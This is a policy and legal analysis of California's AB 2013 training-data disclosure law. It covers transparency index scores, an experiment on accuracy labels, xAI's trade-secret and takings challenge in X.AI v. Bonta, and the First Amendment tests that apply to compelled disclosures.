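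### Businesses choosing a model

A company that wants a model to answer customers in Spanish would like to know how much of the training data was in Spanish, how recent it was and whether the developer had licensed it. PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026), a trade press report, found that OpenAI's and Anthropic's disclosures stopped well short of detailing particular datasets. The formats also differ, so the company has to assemble any comparison itself. It would do better to read OpenAI's European summary for GPT-6 Astra, which at least covers one model and its later releases.

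A bakery owner can judge a model's Spanish by testing it, but testing won't reveal whether the developer trained it on pirated books, which might expose her company to legal trouble. To assess that risk, she needs to know where the developer got the data and on what terms. She may also want a contract in which the developer agrees to pay for any copyright claims. A bakery usually can't demand these things in negotiations the way a bank can.

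There is some evidence that business customers get more information. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no criteria, applied to each company's flagship model. Seven companies submitted reports on themselves, and the researchers compiled reports on the other six from public documents, with help from an AI agent. Two people scored every criterion independently and agreed 89.4 percent of the time, and the companies could then contest the results.

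Twelve criteria concern how a company acquired its data. They include naming the five largest sources of each kind, such as licensed data or data from users. Another five concern the data's properties: size, mix of languages, mix of subjects, whether any third party has access to it, and whether the description is detailed enough for someone else to reproduce the data.

| Company | Data acquisition | Data properties |
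|---|---|---|
| IBM | 100% | 100% |
| AI21 Labs | 92% | 0% |
| Writer | 58% | 40% |
| Meta | 33% | 20% |
| Google | 33% | 0% |
| Anthropic | 25% | 0% |
| Alibaba | 17% | 20% |
| DeepSeek | 17% | 20% |
| Amazon | 17% | 0% |
| OpenAI | 8% | 0% |
| Midjourney | 0% | 0% |
| Mistral | 0% | 0% |
| xAI | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 31% | 15% |

Only IBM named the sources of its licensed data. Apple declined to take part.

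The four companies that sell mainly to businesses, IBM, AI21 Labs, Writer and Amazon, earned on average about five times as many points as the rest on criteria about data, computing power and other inputs. Wan and colleagues suggest that a business building on a model takes on some of its risks and so asks harder questions. IBM advertises to such buyers by warning that some models were trained on pirated data. But four companies are a small sample, and Amazon scored below average on data, so the pattern depends on the other three.

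The index measures how much a company disclosed, not whether the disclosures were true or the data was good. The researchers gathered their reports in mid-2025, before the first California deadline, so the scores can't show what AB 2013 achieved. They do suggest that the law could achieve little, since a developer can complete all twelve items without naming its five largest data sources, giving the mix of languages in the data or letting anyone see it.

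Developers were secretive about their training data before the law. In the first edition of *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), ten developers scored an average of 20 percent on data. In the second edition, *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues still found widespread opacity about copyright status and access to data. The average score across all topics then fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025. Part of that fall may be due to a harder test, because the researchers kept only nine criteria unchanged and made several stricter.

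### An experiment with incomplete information

Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) found that incomplete information can still help people choose. Their paper, *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market*, describes an experiment with 330 people recruited online. Each participant made 30 decisions about whether a skin image showed cancer, whether to approve a loan, or whether a hotel review was fake. They could decide themselves or hand the decision to one of ten simulated AI systems, and they earned 30 coins, worth about ten cents, for each correct result. Good systems were right 90 percent of the time and bad ones 15 percent. Depending on the group, three, six or nine of the ten systems were bad.

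Three groups of 50 saw only the systems' names. Another three groups of 50 also saw an accuracy score for each system, but a third of the bad systems scored as high as the good ones. A final group of 30 faced nine bad systems and saw both the accuracy score and a rating of data quality, which together were enough to identify the good system with certainty.

Accuracy scores raised earnings by about 36 coins per ten decisions when three systems were bad, and by about 24 when six were. That is roughly one more correct answer in ten. With nine bad systems, the gain was small enough to be due to chance. People who saw the scores didn't use AI more often, but they picked better systems when they used it. Members of the final group handed only 58 percent of their decisions to AI, even though they could always find a system that was right nine times in ten.

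The result is stronger evidence for short labels than for California's summaries. The score that helped people measured accuracy, not training data. It was also truthful, took the same form for every system, and was available when people made their choice. Even the data-quality rating was just high or low, whereas an AB 2013 summary describes the data and leaves readers to judge it. No group saw the rating by itself, so its separate effect is unknown. Erlei and colleagues recommend putting such information next to the decision instead of in separate documents like those AB 2013 requires.

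The experiment also gives limited support to Irwin's hope that disclosure would build confidence. Participants given accuracy scores relied on AI about as much as those without them. Only complete information increased participants' use of AI.

### Researchers studying bias

A researcher who wants to know why an image generator draws most doctors as men needs to count the doctors in its training data. Apple discloses that its data includes captioned images, but she can't count doctors from that description. Hong and colleagues could estimate the number of résumés and unblurred faces in CommonPool because the collection is public. To do similar work on a commercial model, she would need its whole training dataset or a large random sample of it.

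Even with full access to the training data, the researcher would also want to know how the developer trained the model. Shen and colleagues explain that representative data is neither necessary nor sufficient for an unbiased model, because a developer can give underrepresented examples more weight during training. The researcher can measure the bias without any disclosure by asking the model for a thousand pictures of doctors, but the data would help her explain it.

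Apple volunteered that it removes material that overlaps with common benchmarks, a detail that researchers can use when they compare models. Wan and colleagues found that none of the 13 companies they studied adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests.

### Inaccurate and ignored disclosures

Requiring companies to disclose better-chosen items would still leave what Shen and colleagues call the enforcement gap, the difference between what companies must disclose and what anyone does to ensure its accuracy. Their main evidence comes from food labels, which advocates of AI transparency often cite as a model. In 1994, the US Food and Drug Administration tested random samples and found that 48 percent of products misstated their vitamin A and C content. The agency later stopped random sampling, and from 1998 to 2008 it obtained only two court injunctions against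 misleading labels.

A training data summary is harder to check than a nutrition label, which a laboratory can verify by testing the food. Nobody can work out from a finished model how many web pages it learned from or whether the people described in them consented. A model can also learn from a document without ever reproducing it. Checking a summary therefore usually requires access to the data or a complaint from someone who knows what the developer did, and AB 2013 does not make any agency responsible for checking. Developers also have a reason to be vague, since a detailed summary could help someone sue them under copyright or privacy law.

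The impact gap is the possibility that even accurate disclosures change nothing. For a disclosure to work, Shen and colleagues argue, readers must understand it, have something better to switch to, and put pressure on companies that leads to better practices:

- *Understanding.* American home buyers receive so many disclosure forms that the forms do little to curb predatory lending.
- *Alternatives.* Most developers train on as much of the internet as they can get, so a customer who objects to one company's data may find that its rivals use much the same.
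- *Response.* After US law required food labels to declare sesame, more products listed it, because companies risked less by over-reporting than by leaving it out. The phrase "may include" protects AI developers in much the same way.

These comparisons are plausible, but they come from other industries. The paper appeared in January 2026, when the first summaries were weeks old, so it could only predict their impact. The specification gap has firmer support, because anyone can compare the posted texts with the goals. The paper and the transparency index share authors, including Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani, so they aren't fully independent.

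The paper recommends that lawmakers choose a clear goal, require the disclosures that serve it, and have every company post them in a common format on a common website. It also recommends giving one agency the main responsibility and enough money to do the work, with penalties proportionate to the violation. Disclosures should be designed for journalists, academics and nonprofits, the paper argues, because they can explain them to everyone else.

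Computer scientists have been asked for ways to check a developer's statements without opening its data to the public. An author might plant a unique nonsense sentence in her web pages and later test whether a model had learned it, although developers could filter such sentences out. Cryptography might let a developer commit to a fixed dataset before training and later prove that it had used nothing else. Making these methods work on very large models is still a research problem.

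### The case for modest disclosure

Even a thin summary can be better than no disclosure. xAI scored zero on all 12 criteria for data acquisition in 2025. Its California disclosure is vague, but it lists the kinds of sources xAI used and the month in which it began training each of eight models. Given how secretive the company is, it probably wouldn't have published these facts without AB 2013.

People can also check a public statement against other evidence. Johnston compared Anthropic's list of sources with what was known about its scanned and pirated books, and argued that the list was incomplete. An employee who knows what went into a model could make the same comparison with better information. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Newsom requested, recommends a "trust but verify" approach and names data acquisition as an area where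 the public knows too little. It pairs disclosure with whistleblower protection and outside evaluation, neither of which AB 2013 provides.

Rights holders may find leads in the summaries. A photographer who learns that a developer licensed pictures can ask her agency whether it supplied them, and a publisher can block a crawler that a summary names. Rights holders who sue may learn much more. Shen and colleagues cite *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, a copyright case in which a federal court allowed data owners to inspect training data. A summary could help a plaintiff decide which datasets to ask about, though one that names no datasets won't help much.

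Writing a summary may also improve a developer's own records. Staff of the California Senate Judiciary Committee quoted a framework by Kasia Chmielinski and colleagues, who argue that documentation makes people who build AI systems reflect on their decisions. Developers can benefit in this way even if nobody reads the summary, but only if they investigate their data before writing it.

Researchers and lawyers have already used the summaries. Shen and colleagues examined the summaries from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and concluded that none was specific enough to guarantee protection of personal data or copyright. It is harder to tell whether the summaries have influenced purchases, because companies seldom publish their reasons for choosing a supplier. The law firm Goodwin treated OpenAI's and Anthropic's summaries as early guides to compliance and thought that many developers had been waiting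 for them. If those developers copy the wording, they will usually answer "may include" too.

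## The trade-secret objection and the takings claim

In 2024 the California Chamber of Commerce objected that a developer's selection of data is itself proprietary. Two companies can copy the same billion web pages, but one may know which pages to discard and which small archive is worth paying for, and a rival that learned this could skip months of experiments. Supporters of AB 2013 reply that the summary the law requires isn't that detailed. In a court brief filed with a coalition of 28 scholars and civil society groups, the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026) compares the summary to an ingredient label. Developers don't have to produce their datasets, identify their algorithms or reveal their source code.

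The comparison to food labels works less well for cola than for bread, because some of cola's ingredients are secret. Food labels let the manufacturer list such ingredients as "natural flavors". Hattingh (2026) points out in *xAI’s Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency* that AB 2013 has no exception for trade secrets. A developer therefore can't withhold an answer because it is valuable. Whether the developer can write something as general as "natural flavors" depends on how little detail a "high-level summary" may contain.

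### X.AI LLC v. Bonta

xAI took the objection to court on 29 December 2025, suing California's attorney general, Rob Bonta. According to Goodwin, the company asked for a declaration that the law is unconstitutional and a permanent order against enforcing it. Its main claim relies on the Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment, under which the government may not take private property for public use without just compensation. xAI also claims that the law compels speech and is too vague.

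The case is before Judge Jesus Bernal of the Central District of California, in Riverside. On 16 January 2026, xAI asked him for a preliminary injunction. To get one, a company has to show that it will probably win, that it faces harm no later judgment could repair, and that the balance of hardship and the public interest favor it. California filed its opposition on 2 February, and the judge heard argument on 23 February. He then asked the state for another filing. xAI complained that in its answer the state still hadn't properly told the court and the company whether it planned any enforcement action, according to Law360's *X.AI LLC v. Rob Bonta* (2026).

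Bernal denied the injunction on 4 March, the date given in legal citations to the order. Bloomberg Law and Insurance Journal's *xAI Loses Bid to Halt California AI Data Disclosure Law* (2026), which carries a Reuters report, date the ruling to Thursday, 5 March. California had argued that xAI had no standing, meaning no real injury that would entitle it to sue. PPC Land reports that Bernal disagreed, because xAI had posted only a limited summary and clearly didn't want to add to it, and the state wouldn't rule out enforcement.

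xAI appealed on 17 March and filed its opening brief on 15 May, according to CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026), a page by an advocacy group that supports the law. California's brief was due on 15 July and its supporters' briefs a week later.

### What makes information a trade secret

California and federal law define trade secrets in much the same way. Information is a trade secret if it has economic value because other people don't generally know it, and if its owner has made reasonable efforts to keep it secret. A recipe, a customer list or a manufacturing temperature can qualify. The owner doesn't need to register anything, and protection lasts until the secret gets out. A competitor doesn't violate trade-secret law by working out the same information independently.

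xAI argued in its January motion that three kinds of information about its datasets pass the test:

- *Sources.* If rivals knew where xAI got its data, they would immediately acquire whatever they lacked. The company gives legal data as an example. Many developers might use the websites of federal and state courts, while a few might use less obvious sources, such as the legal site Justia, or collect lawyers' briefs that aren't public.
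- *Size.* A rival that knew how much data xAI used could estimate what was missing from its own collection.
- *Cleaning.* xAI's methods for cleaning and refining data reveal which data it believes improves a model most.

xAI submitted a sworn declaration describing how it keeps its datasets secret. Employees sign confidentiality agreements. The company limits access to those who need a dataset for a particular project, withdraws access afterwards, and runs exercises that simulate a break-in. Courts usually look for these measures, and they are the strongest part of xAI's claim.

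CAIDP objects that xAI is claiming ownership of personal data, commercial information and copyrighted works that it obtained from other people. That objection would answer a claim to the works themselves, but xAI claims only its selection of them as a secret. It cites a 2006 decision by a federal court in California, which held that a novel combination of public information can be a trade secret. Nobody outside xAI knows which web pages it kept, even though anyone can read the individual pages.

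xAI also points to copyright cases such as *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, in which judges have issued protective orders to keep AI training data confidential. Those orders cover material that one side hands over for the other side's lawyers and experts to inspect. They are good evidence that the data itself is sensitive, but weaker evidence about a summary of it.

AB 2013 requires much less than xAI's list of secrets might suggest:

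| What xAI wants to keep secret | What section 3111 requires | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Sources of its data | "The sources or owners of the datasets" | Large if a developer must name each source, small if it may describe groups |
| Amount of data | Number of data points, in general ranges | Small |
| The best mixture of public and private sources, and of text, images and audio | Types of data points, and whether the developer bought or licensed datasets, but no proportions | Small |
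| Cleaning and refining methods | Whether and why the developer cleaned the data, but not how | Very small |
| How it values individual datasets | How the datasets further the system's intended purpose | Depends on whether a general sentence is enough |

Karthik Kumar, a partner at the law firm Finnegan who isn't involved in the case, is more sympathetic to xAI. He says in the firm's *What xAI's Challenge to California's Generative AI Disclosure Law Means* (2026) that disclosures about cleaning and processing could expose competitive strategy. They could if the law required developers to describe their methods, but the enacted version doesn't. xAI's lawyers partly accept this, arguing that the items on copyrighted material, personal information and cleaning would reveal trade secrets only if a "yes" or "no" isn't enough.

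Hattingh, writing for the Institute for Law & AI, explains that companies can more easily claim specific instructions as trade secrets than general descriptions, because a competitor can copy the instructions directly. For example, a developer could disclose that it filters its data without revealing how a new filter works. Hattingh concludes that if xAI had to disclose only as much as OpenAI and Anthropic have, it would be "highly unusual" for that information to be a trade secret.

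### The judge's finding

Bernal decided the takings claim at this first step. He accepted that datasets are important in AI training and that, hypothetically, datasets and details about them could be trade secrets. But he found that xAI was unlikely to succeed "based on the Complaint as pled" (order quoted in Nathan, Jameson and Hadzimehmodovic, *Trade Secrets 2026*, 2026), because the company had described the AI industry in general without showing what it had that others didn't.

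The Ninth Circuit requires the owner of a trade secret to identify it precisely enough to separate it from what people in the field already know. xAI fell well short of that, according to PPC Land's account of the order. The company acknowledged that many AI companies' datasets overlap and argued that the differences give each company an advantage, but it didn't allege that its own datasets were unique, or much larger or smaller than its competitors', or that it cleaned them in a distinctive way. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes the judge's complaint about "generalizations and hypotheticals". The example about legal data fits that description, since it concerns what some developers "may use" and doesn't mention anything xAI has used.

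A company can't describe its secret in a public complaint without losing it, but xAI could have said more than it did. For instance, it could have alleged that it licensed certain sources no competitor has, without naming them. The law firm Jones Walker calls the trade-secret argument the most intuitive of xAI's three theories and "currently the weakest on the record". The judge's finding therefore reflects how little xAI had shown by March 2026, and better evidence could change it.

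### Appropriation and the right to exclude

Even if xAI proves that it has trade secrets and that AB 2013 would expose them, it must still show that the exposure is a taking. Its more ambitious theory is that the law is a *per se* taking, an outright appropriation for which the government must always pay, however good its reasons.

xAI's takings theory combines two Supreme Court decisions. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984), a case about test data that a pesticide maker had submitted to federal regulators, the Court held that trade secrets can be property under the Takings Clause. It also wrote that the right to exclude others is "central to the very definition" of this kind of property. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the Court held that a California regulation giving union organizers access to farms for up to three hours a day, 120 days a year, was a per se taking because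 it appropriated the growers' right to keep people off their land. xAI argues from these cases that nothing remains of a trade secret once it is public, so a law requiring the owner to publish it takes the entire property.

One difficulty with the takings claim is that nobody acquires the property. A state that builds a road across a field gets the land, but a published trade secret stops being a secret for everyone. xAI responds by citing *Armstrong v. United States* (1960), in which the government had to compensate suppliers for making their legal claims on unfinished boats worthless. The parallel is reasonable, but Hattingh knows of no case in which an owner has won a per se takings claim over trade secrets.

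He also thinks California could defend the law as a condition of doing business, since a developer that doesn't want to publish a summary can stay out of the California market. The defense is weaker for models a company had already released, because it can't go back and decide not to offer them. It would be stronger on the narrower reading of the first deadline, which covers only models still on offer.

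xAI's choice of remedy raises another problem. The Takings Clause doesn't forbid takings but requires the government to pay for them, so an owner normally sues for money. In *Monsanto* itself, the Court refused to block the federal law because the company could seek compensation afterwards. xAI replies that AB 2013 provides no means of compensation. It cites a 2023 decision in which a federal appeals court let drugmakers seek an injunction against a Minnesota law that made them give away insulin. In that case, though, the companies would have had to sue again and again as they handed over more insulin. A secret can be lost only once, and a single lawsuit might settle its price.

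### The three-factor test

Courts apply a more flexible test to most takings claims against regulations. It comes from *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. City of New York* (1978), in which the Supreme Court allowed New York to stop the owner of Grand Central Terminal from building an office tower above it. A court weighs the economic harm to the owner, the character of the government's action, and how far the law upsets the reasonable expectations behind the owner's investment. xAI argues that it wins on all three factors and has reserved the right to ask the Supreme Court to overrule *Penn Central*.

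xAI says that disclosure would cause it economic harm by letting rivals replicate its models and destroying the value of its secrets. This assumes that the summary would reveal those secrets, which Bernal found xAI hadn't shown. The argument also overstates what a rival could do with a list of sources, because copying Grok would still take the engineers, the computing power and the data.

On the character of the government's action, xAI argues that the law gives developers no way to mark information as confidential and helps almost nobody but competitors. xAI says consumers care how well a model performs and can't judge it by its datasets. It also argues that the law lacks the "public use" that the Takings Clause requires, although courts accept almost any plausible public benefit as a public use.

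Hattingh gives several reasons why the public might want the information. The dates of the data show where a model's answers may be outdated, and the sources help outsiders estimate the risk that someone has planted harmful material in them. Some risks become clear only after publication, as when scientists discover that a common ingredient is toxic. He concedes to xAI that the public's interest is less obvious than it is for food, and that disclosure to a regulator might serve part of that interest with less harm to the company.

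Expectations are the most important factor in trade-secret cases, and xAI bases its argument about them on timing. The company began building its models in the spring of 2023, the year before Irwin introduced AB 2013. xAI says that it invested expecting state and federal trade-secret law to protect its work, and that AB 2013 then reached back to January 2022, when no developer could have known about the duty to disclose.

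The complaint about 2022 is odd coming from xAI, which didn't exist that year and would have had the same obligations if the Legislature had chosen January 2023. The argument would suit a developer that released a model in early 2022 much better. The narrower point that xAI chose some of its data before the bill existed does help it. But by the dates in xAI's own summary, only Grok 1 and Grok 1.5 began training before Irwin introduced the bill. Training for Grok 2 began the month after, and training for Grok 3 and Grok 4 began in September 2024, after both houses had passed the bill. xAI may have collected some of the data for those models earlier, but that is a matter of evidence too.

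*Monsanto* shows why the dates matter. Over the years, Congress had changed the rules for pesticide data, and the Court treated each period separately:

- Before late 1972, the law was silent about confidentiality, so Monsanto had no reasonable expectation of secrecy and no claim.
- From 1972 to 1978, the law let a company mark its trade secrets and promised not to disclose them. Using or publishing that data in breach of the promise could be a taking.
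- After 1978, the law spelled out which data the government could use and disclose. A company that submitted data anyway had accepted the terms.

The data for xAI's later models resembles the data Monsanto submitted after 1978, because xAI knew about AB 2013 when it trained them. The data for Grok 1 is harder to classify. xAI would compare it to the data Monsanto submitted between 1972 and 1978, and treat trade-secret law as a promise of confidentiality. But trade-secret statutes mainly let a company sue people who steal or leak its secrets, and California never promised that it wouldn't require AI developers to describe their data. On that view, xAI's position in 2023 was closer to Monsanto's before 1972.

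California replied in its February opposition, quoted in xAI's *Brief for Amicus Curiae X.AI LLC in Support of Petitioner* (2026), that generative AI is new but the company "should have expected that it would face increased regulatory scrutiny". Hattingh agrees, citing California's existing disclosure laws for cleaning products, cookware and pesticides. But expecting scrutiny is not the same as expecting a duty to publish particular facts. Almost any company could expect some regulation someday, and if that were enough, the expectations factor would protect hardly anyone. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, is more cautious and accepts that the law's coverage of models released before it existed could strengthen the takings claim.

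### Tobacco ingredients and drug prices

Two appeals court decisions come closest to xAI's case, and they reached opposite results.

In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), the First Circuit considered a Massachusetts law requiring tobacco companies to report the ingredients added to each brand, in order of quantity. The state could publish the lists if it found that doing so might benefit public health. The court ruled for the companies. It thought their loss was "potentially tremendous", because the lists would make it much easier for competitors to copy a brand. It also thought the state needed to show more than a possible benefit. The judges in the majority didn't agree on the reasoning. The main opinion used the *Penn Central* factors, while Judge Selya would have treated the law as a per se taking.

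*Reilly* is xAI's best precedent, since it concerns ingredients and a heavily regulated industry. xAI's lawyers compared training data to ingredients at the February hearing, according to the transcript cited by Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology. But Massachusetts wanted a list of every additive in each brand, in order of amount, which is close to a recipe. An equivalent AI law would require xAI to name every dataset used for each version of Grok and rank them by size. AB 2013 doesn't require a ranking or a separate answer for each dataset. *Reilly* also doesn't bind courts in California.

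*Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* does bind them. The case concerns a 2018 Oregon law that requires drugmakers to report on certain expensive drugs and explain large price increases. The state can post the reports online but may publish trade secrets only if it decides that the public interest requires it, according to PYMNTS. PhRMA, the industry's trade association, sued in 2019, and the Ninth Circuit upheld the law 2–1 in August 2025.

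xAI's Supreme Court brief summarizes the takings part of the decision in order to attack it. The Ninth Circuit declined to apply the per se rule to intangible property such as trade secrets. Under *Penn Central*, it held that drugmakers choose to operate in a highly regulated market and so couldn't reasonably expect their secrets to stay safe from new disclosure laws. It also gave weight to the fact that Oregon wasn't physically invading anything. xAI objects that pesticides were highly regulated too, and Monsanto still won protection for some of its data. That is true, although Monsanto won it for the years in which the government had promised confidentiality.

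*Stolfi* makes xAI's per se theory very hard to win below the Supreme Court. It weakens the regulatory theory less, because Oregon's law and AB 2013 differ in ways that help xAI. Few people would have called generative AI a highly regulated industry in early 2023. Oregon's officials also decide case by case whether to publish a trade secret, and AB 2013 has no such step. Sokhansanj contrasts AB 2013 with SB 53, California's law on catastrophic AI risks, which lets developers redact trade secrets from what they publish. California's best answer is that AB 2013 protects secrets at an earlier stage, by requiring only a general summary.

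The Supreme Court may yet change *Stolfi*. PhRMA filed its petition on 20 February 2026 (U.S. Supreme Court, *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America, Petitioner v. Sean O'Day*, 2026). The case is now named for O'Day, the new Oregon official in charge of the law. One of the petition's two questions is whether companies in "highly regulated" industries categorically lack reasonable expectations in their trade secrets (PhRMA, 2026). xAI filed its brief supporting the petition on 26 March, three weeks after losing before Bernal.

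On 22 June the Court asked the federal government whether it should hear the case (Moreno, 2026, *Justices Seek Solicitor General's Views On Drug Pricing Law*). The justices do this for only about a dozen petitions a term. Morgan (2026), in *Justices’ “CVSG” Signals Interest in Drug Companies’ Challenge*, cites an estimate that they later hear 70 to 75 percent of such cases. Morgan works for the Washington Legal Foundation, which opposes Oregon's law, but the request does suggest the Court is interested. The request doesn't suspend the Ninth Circuit's decision, which remains binding in California unless the justices overturn it.

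### Three disclosures tested

The dispute is easier to judge with particular sentences that a developer might have to publish.

A developer's statement that it used publicly available web data can't be a trade secret. Every large developer uses web data, and xAI said so in its own summary. The statement reveals nothing that competitors didn't already assume, so there is no property for the state to take.

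Suppose that a developer paid for forty years of repair logs from a manufacturer called Halvorsen Elevators (both companies are invented), and that its chatbot is much better than others at diagnosing faults in machines. Both companies have signed confidentiality agreements. Because the name of the source is valuable and hidden, it passes the test for a trade secret. Publishing the sentence "We licensed maintenance records from Halvorsen Elevators" would reveal it to competitors. If the license isn't exclusive, they could call Halvorsen the next day. If it is exclusive, they couldn't get the same records, but they would know that repair logs are worth having and could approach another manufacturer.

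Whether publishing the name would be a taking is less certain. If the court treats the name as separate property, the developer loses all of the name's value, but the loss may be small if the court considers the developer's whole collection of data. The date of the license also matters, because a developer that signed it in 2025 knew about AB 2013. California could avoid the question by accepting "repair records licensed from an equipment manufacturer" as a description of the source. Users would then learn what kind of data the chatbot was trained on without the developer disclosing Halvorsen's name.

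A competitor would learn very little from a statement that a developer's datasets contain between 10 trillion and 50 trillion tokens. xAI has already posted a similar range in its summary, and a company can hardly claim that a figure on its website is secret. A narrow figure for one unusual dataset could be more sensitive. If the developer had to report that a dataset contained 2.1 million repair logs, a rival would know roughly how many logs it needed to catch up. But the law permits general ranges and doesn't require a separate number for each dataset.

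Only the elevator example gives xAI a serious argument, and it depends on reading "sources or owners" to require names. The summaries other companies have posted suggest that developers don't read the phrase that way. Sokhansanj argues that if the attorney general treats OpenAI's and Anthropic's general answers as sufficient, xAI would probably have to show why its own summary would reveal more than theirs.

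### Evidence that keeps the secret

xAI could make a much more specific case later without publishing what it wants to protect. Courts hear trade-secret disputes regularly and have ways of doing so. A party can file documents under seal, so that only the judge and the other side see them. A protective order can limit them further, to the opposing lawyers and outside experts who promise not to use them for anything else. The public version then has black bars where the secret was. The order in *Tremblay*, which xAI cites as proof that training data is valuable, is an example of how this works.

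xAI would first need to file a list of the particular facts it considers secret, matching each to the item in section 3111 that would expose it. For example, "our data sources" would be too broad, but "the identity of the four companies in Exhibit B" would be specific enough, and Exhibit B could stay sealed. xAI would also need to explain why a general description of those companies wouldn't satisfy the law.

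An outside expert could then compare the list with what is already public, including research papers, rivals' California summaries and xAI's own summary. Anything found there isn't secret, and removing it from the claim would make the rest more convincing. Contracts for licensed data would help show secrecy if they contain confidentiality clauses, and the prices would help show value.

xAI could measure that value more directly by training two otherwise identical small models, one with a disputed dataset and one without it, and testing both on the same tasks. If the first diagnosed 80 percent of faults and the second 55 percent, the dataset would clearly be valuable. To show that the dataset's name is also valuable, xAI would need evidence that a competitor who learned the name could get the data or a good substitute.

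California could test all this by questioning xAI's witnesses and hiring its own expert. It could also make much of the evidence unnecessary by stating that developers may describe their sources in groups rather than individually. xAI would then have little left to protect, but an author trying to find out whether her book was used would learn less from every developer's summary.

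## The compelled-speech claim

xAI's First Amendment claim doesn't depend on whether the company has any trade secrets. xAI argues that California can't make it publish statements about its training data, even accurate ones that would be useless to a rival, because freedom of speech includes the freedom to stay silent.

The Supreme Court developed that principle, which also protects businesses, in cases about beliefs. In *West Virginia State Board of Education v. Barnette* (1943), it held that a state couldn't make schoolchildren salute the flag. In *Wooley v. Maynard* (1977), it let a New Hampshire driver cover the motto "Live Free or Die" on his license plate. The Court later applied the principle to facts. In *Riley v. National Federation of the Blind* (1988), it struck down a North Carolina law that made professional fundraisers tell potential donors what share of past donations had reached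 charities. The figure was accurate and donors might well have wanted it, but the Court reasoned that making people say something they otherwise wouldn't changes the content of their speech.

Even true statements can raise the problem, because the government chooses which ones to require. If a city made every bookshop post the number of its titles that critics had called immoral, the number might be correct, but the shop would be passing on the city's opinion of its books.

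Yet American law requires businesses to disclose many facts, such as the ingredients in a cereal or the interest rate on a loan, and hardly anyone objects. Few of these requirements would survive under the standard that protected the schoolchildren. Courts have therefore developed less demanding tests for commercial speech, and most of the First Amendment dispute over AB 2013 is about which test applies.

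### Strict scrutiny, Central Hudson and Zauderer

Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, set out the three tests and how laws usually fare under them:

| Test | When courts apply it | What the law must satisfy | Usual result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | The law dictates what someone says, and no exception applies | Narrow tailoring to a compelling state interest | The law fails |
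| *Central Hudson* | The speech is commercial | A substantial interest, which the law directly advances without being more extensive than necessary | Either side can win |
| *Zauderer* | The state compels commercial speech that is purely factual and uncontroversial | A reasonable relation to a substantial interest, with no unjustified or undue burden | The law survives |

The two milder tests are named after Supreme Court cases about advertising. In *Central Hudson* (1980), the Court struck down New York's ban on promotional advertising by an electric utility. In *Zauderer* (1985), an Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might still owe court costs. The Court let Ohio require him to say so. It reasoned that the law protects commercial speech mainly because the information is valuable to consumers, so an advertiser has little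 protected interest in withholding facts from them.

AB 2013 requires developers to disclose whether their training data includes personal information, and how hard that requirement is to defend depends on which standard a court applies. Under strict scrutiny, California would have to explain why it couldn't protect people without compelling speech, for example by testing chatbots itself and publishing the results. Under *Central Hudson*, it would need good reason to think that the disclosure helps people and that it isn't demanding more than they need. Under *Zauderer*, a sensible connection between the disclosure and a consumer's decision would usually be enough.

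The two milder tests apply only to commercial speech. The Supreme Court describes the core of commercial speech as speech that does no more than propose a commercial transaction. An advertisement offering Grok for a monthly fee fits that description, and an essay on immigration doesn't. A web page about training data is harder to classify because it neither offers anything for sale nor takes a side in a public debate.

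### Pregnancy centers, social media and cell phones

*NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018) concerned a California law on crisis pregnancy centers, which try to persuade women not to have abortions. The law required licensed centers to post a notice that the state offered free or low-cost services, including abortion. The Supreme Court refused to apply *Zauderer* because the notice described the state's services instead of the centers' own, and because abortion was a controversial topic.

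In its January 2026 motion, xAI cites *NIFLA* as a case in which the law triggered strict scrutiny. The Court did call the notice that the law required a content-based regulation, which normally leads to strict scrutiny. But it didn't need to apply that standard, because it held that the notice failed even intermediate scrutiny, the level that *Central Hudson* represents, partly because California could have advertised its services itself.

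The Court also rejected a requirement that unlicensed centers disclose their status, finding that it failed even *Zauderer*'s lenient test. A center with a two-word billboard would have had to add a 29-word notice in as many as 13 languages.

In *NIFLA*, the Court wrote that it didn't question the legality of long-accepted health and safety warnings or "purely factual and uncontroversial disclosures about commercial products", which helps California a great deal. In a Supreme Court brief of March 2026, xAI acknowledges the part about warnings in a footnote but omits the part about commercial products.

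*X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), brought by another of Elon Musk's companies, is xAI's best precedent in the Ninth Circuit. California had required large social media companies to report how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech, racism, misinformation and foreign political interference. The trial judge applied *Zauderer* and let the law stand. The Ninth Circuit considered the same law and facts but found that X Corp. would probably win, because the court decided that the reports were not commercial speech and applied strict scrutiny.

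The appeals court was concerned that the reports would reveal opinions. It gave the example of whether a company treats posts about election fraud as misinformation, as passages in The Volokh Conspiracy show. A company that answers has taken a position on a political dispute. But the court suggested that a platform's existing terms of service may be commercial speech, and its ruling covered only the reports on the state's chosen categories. It sent the case back for the trial judge to decide whether the rest of the law could stand without the reporting requirement, according to Midpage's summary of *X Corp. v. Bonta*. xAI's motion describes the ruling more broadly, as covering reports on terms of service and moderation policies in general.

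In *CTIA v. City of Berkeley* (2019), by contrast, the Ninth Circuit applied *Zauderer* and refused to block the city's ordinance. Berkeley required shops to warn buyers that carrying a switched-on cell phone in a pocket might expose them to more radiation than federal guidelines allow. Phone retailers disliked the notice and scientists disagreed about the danger, but the court reasoned that the notice was literally true and didn't make retailers "take sides in a heated political controversy". The city needed only an interest that was "more than trivial".

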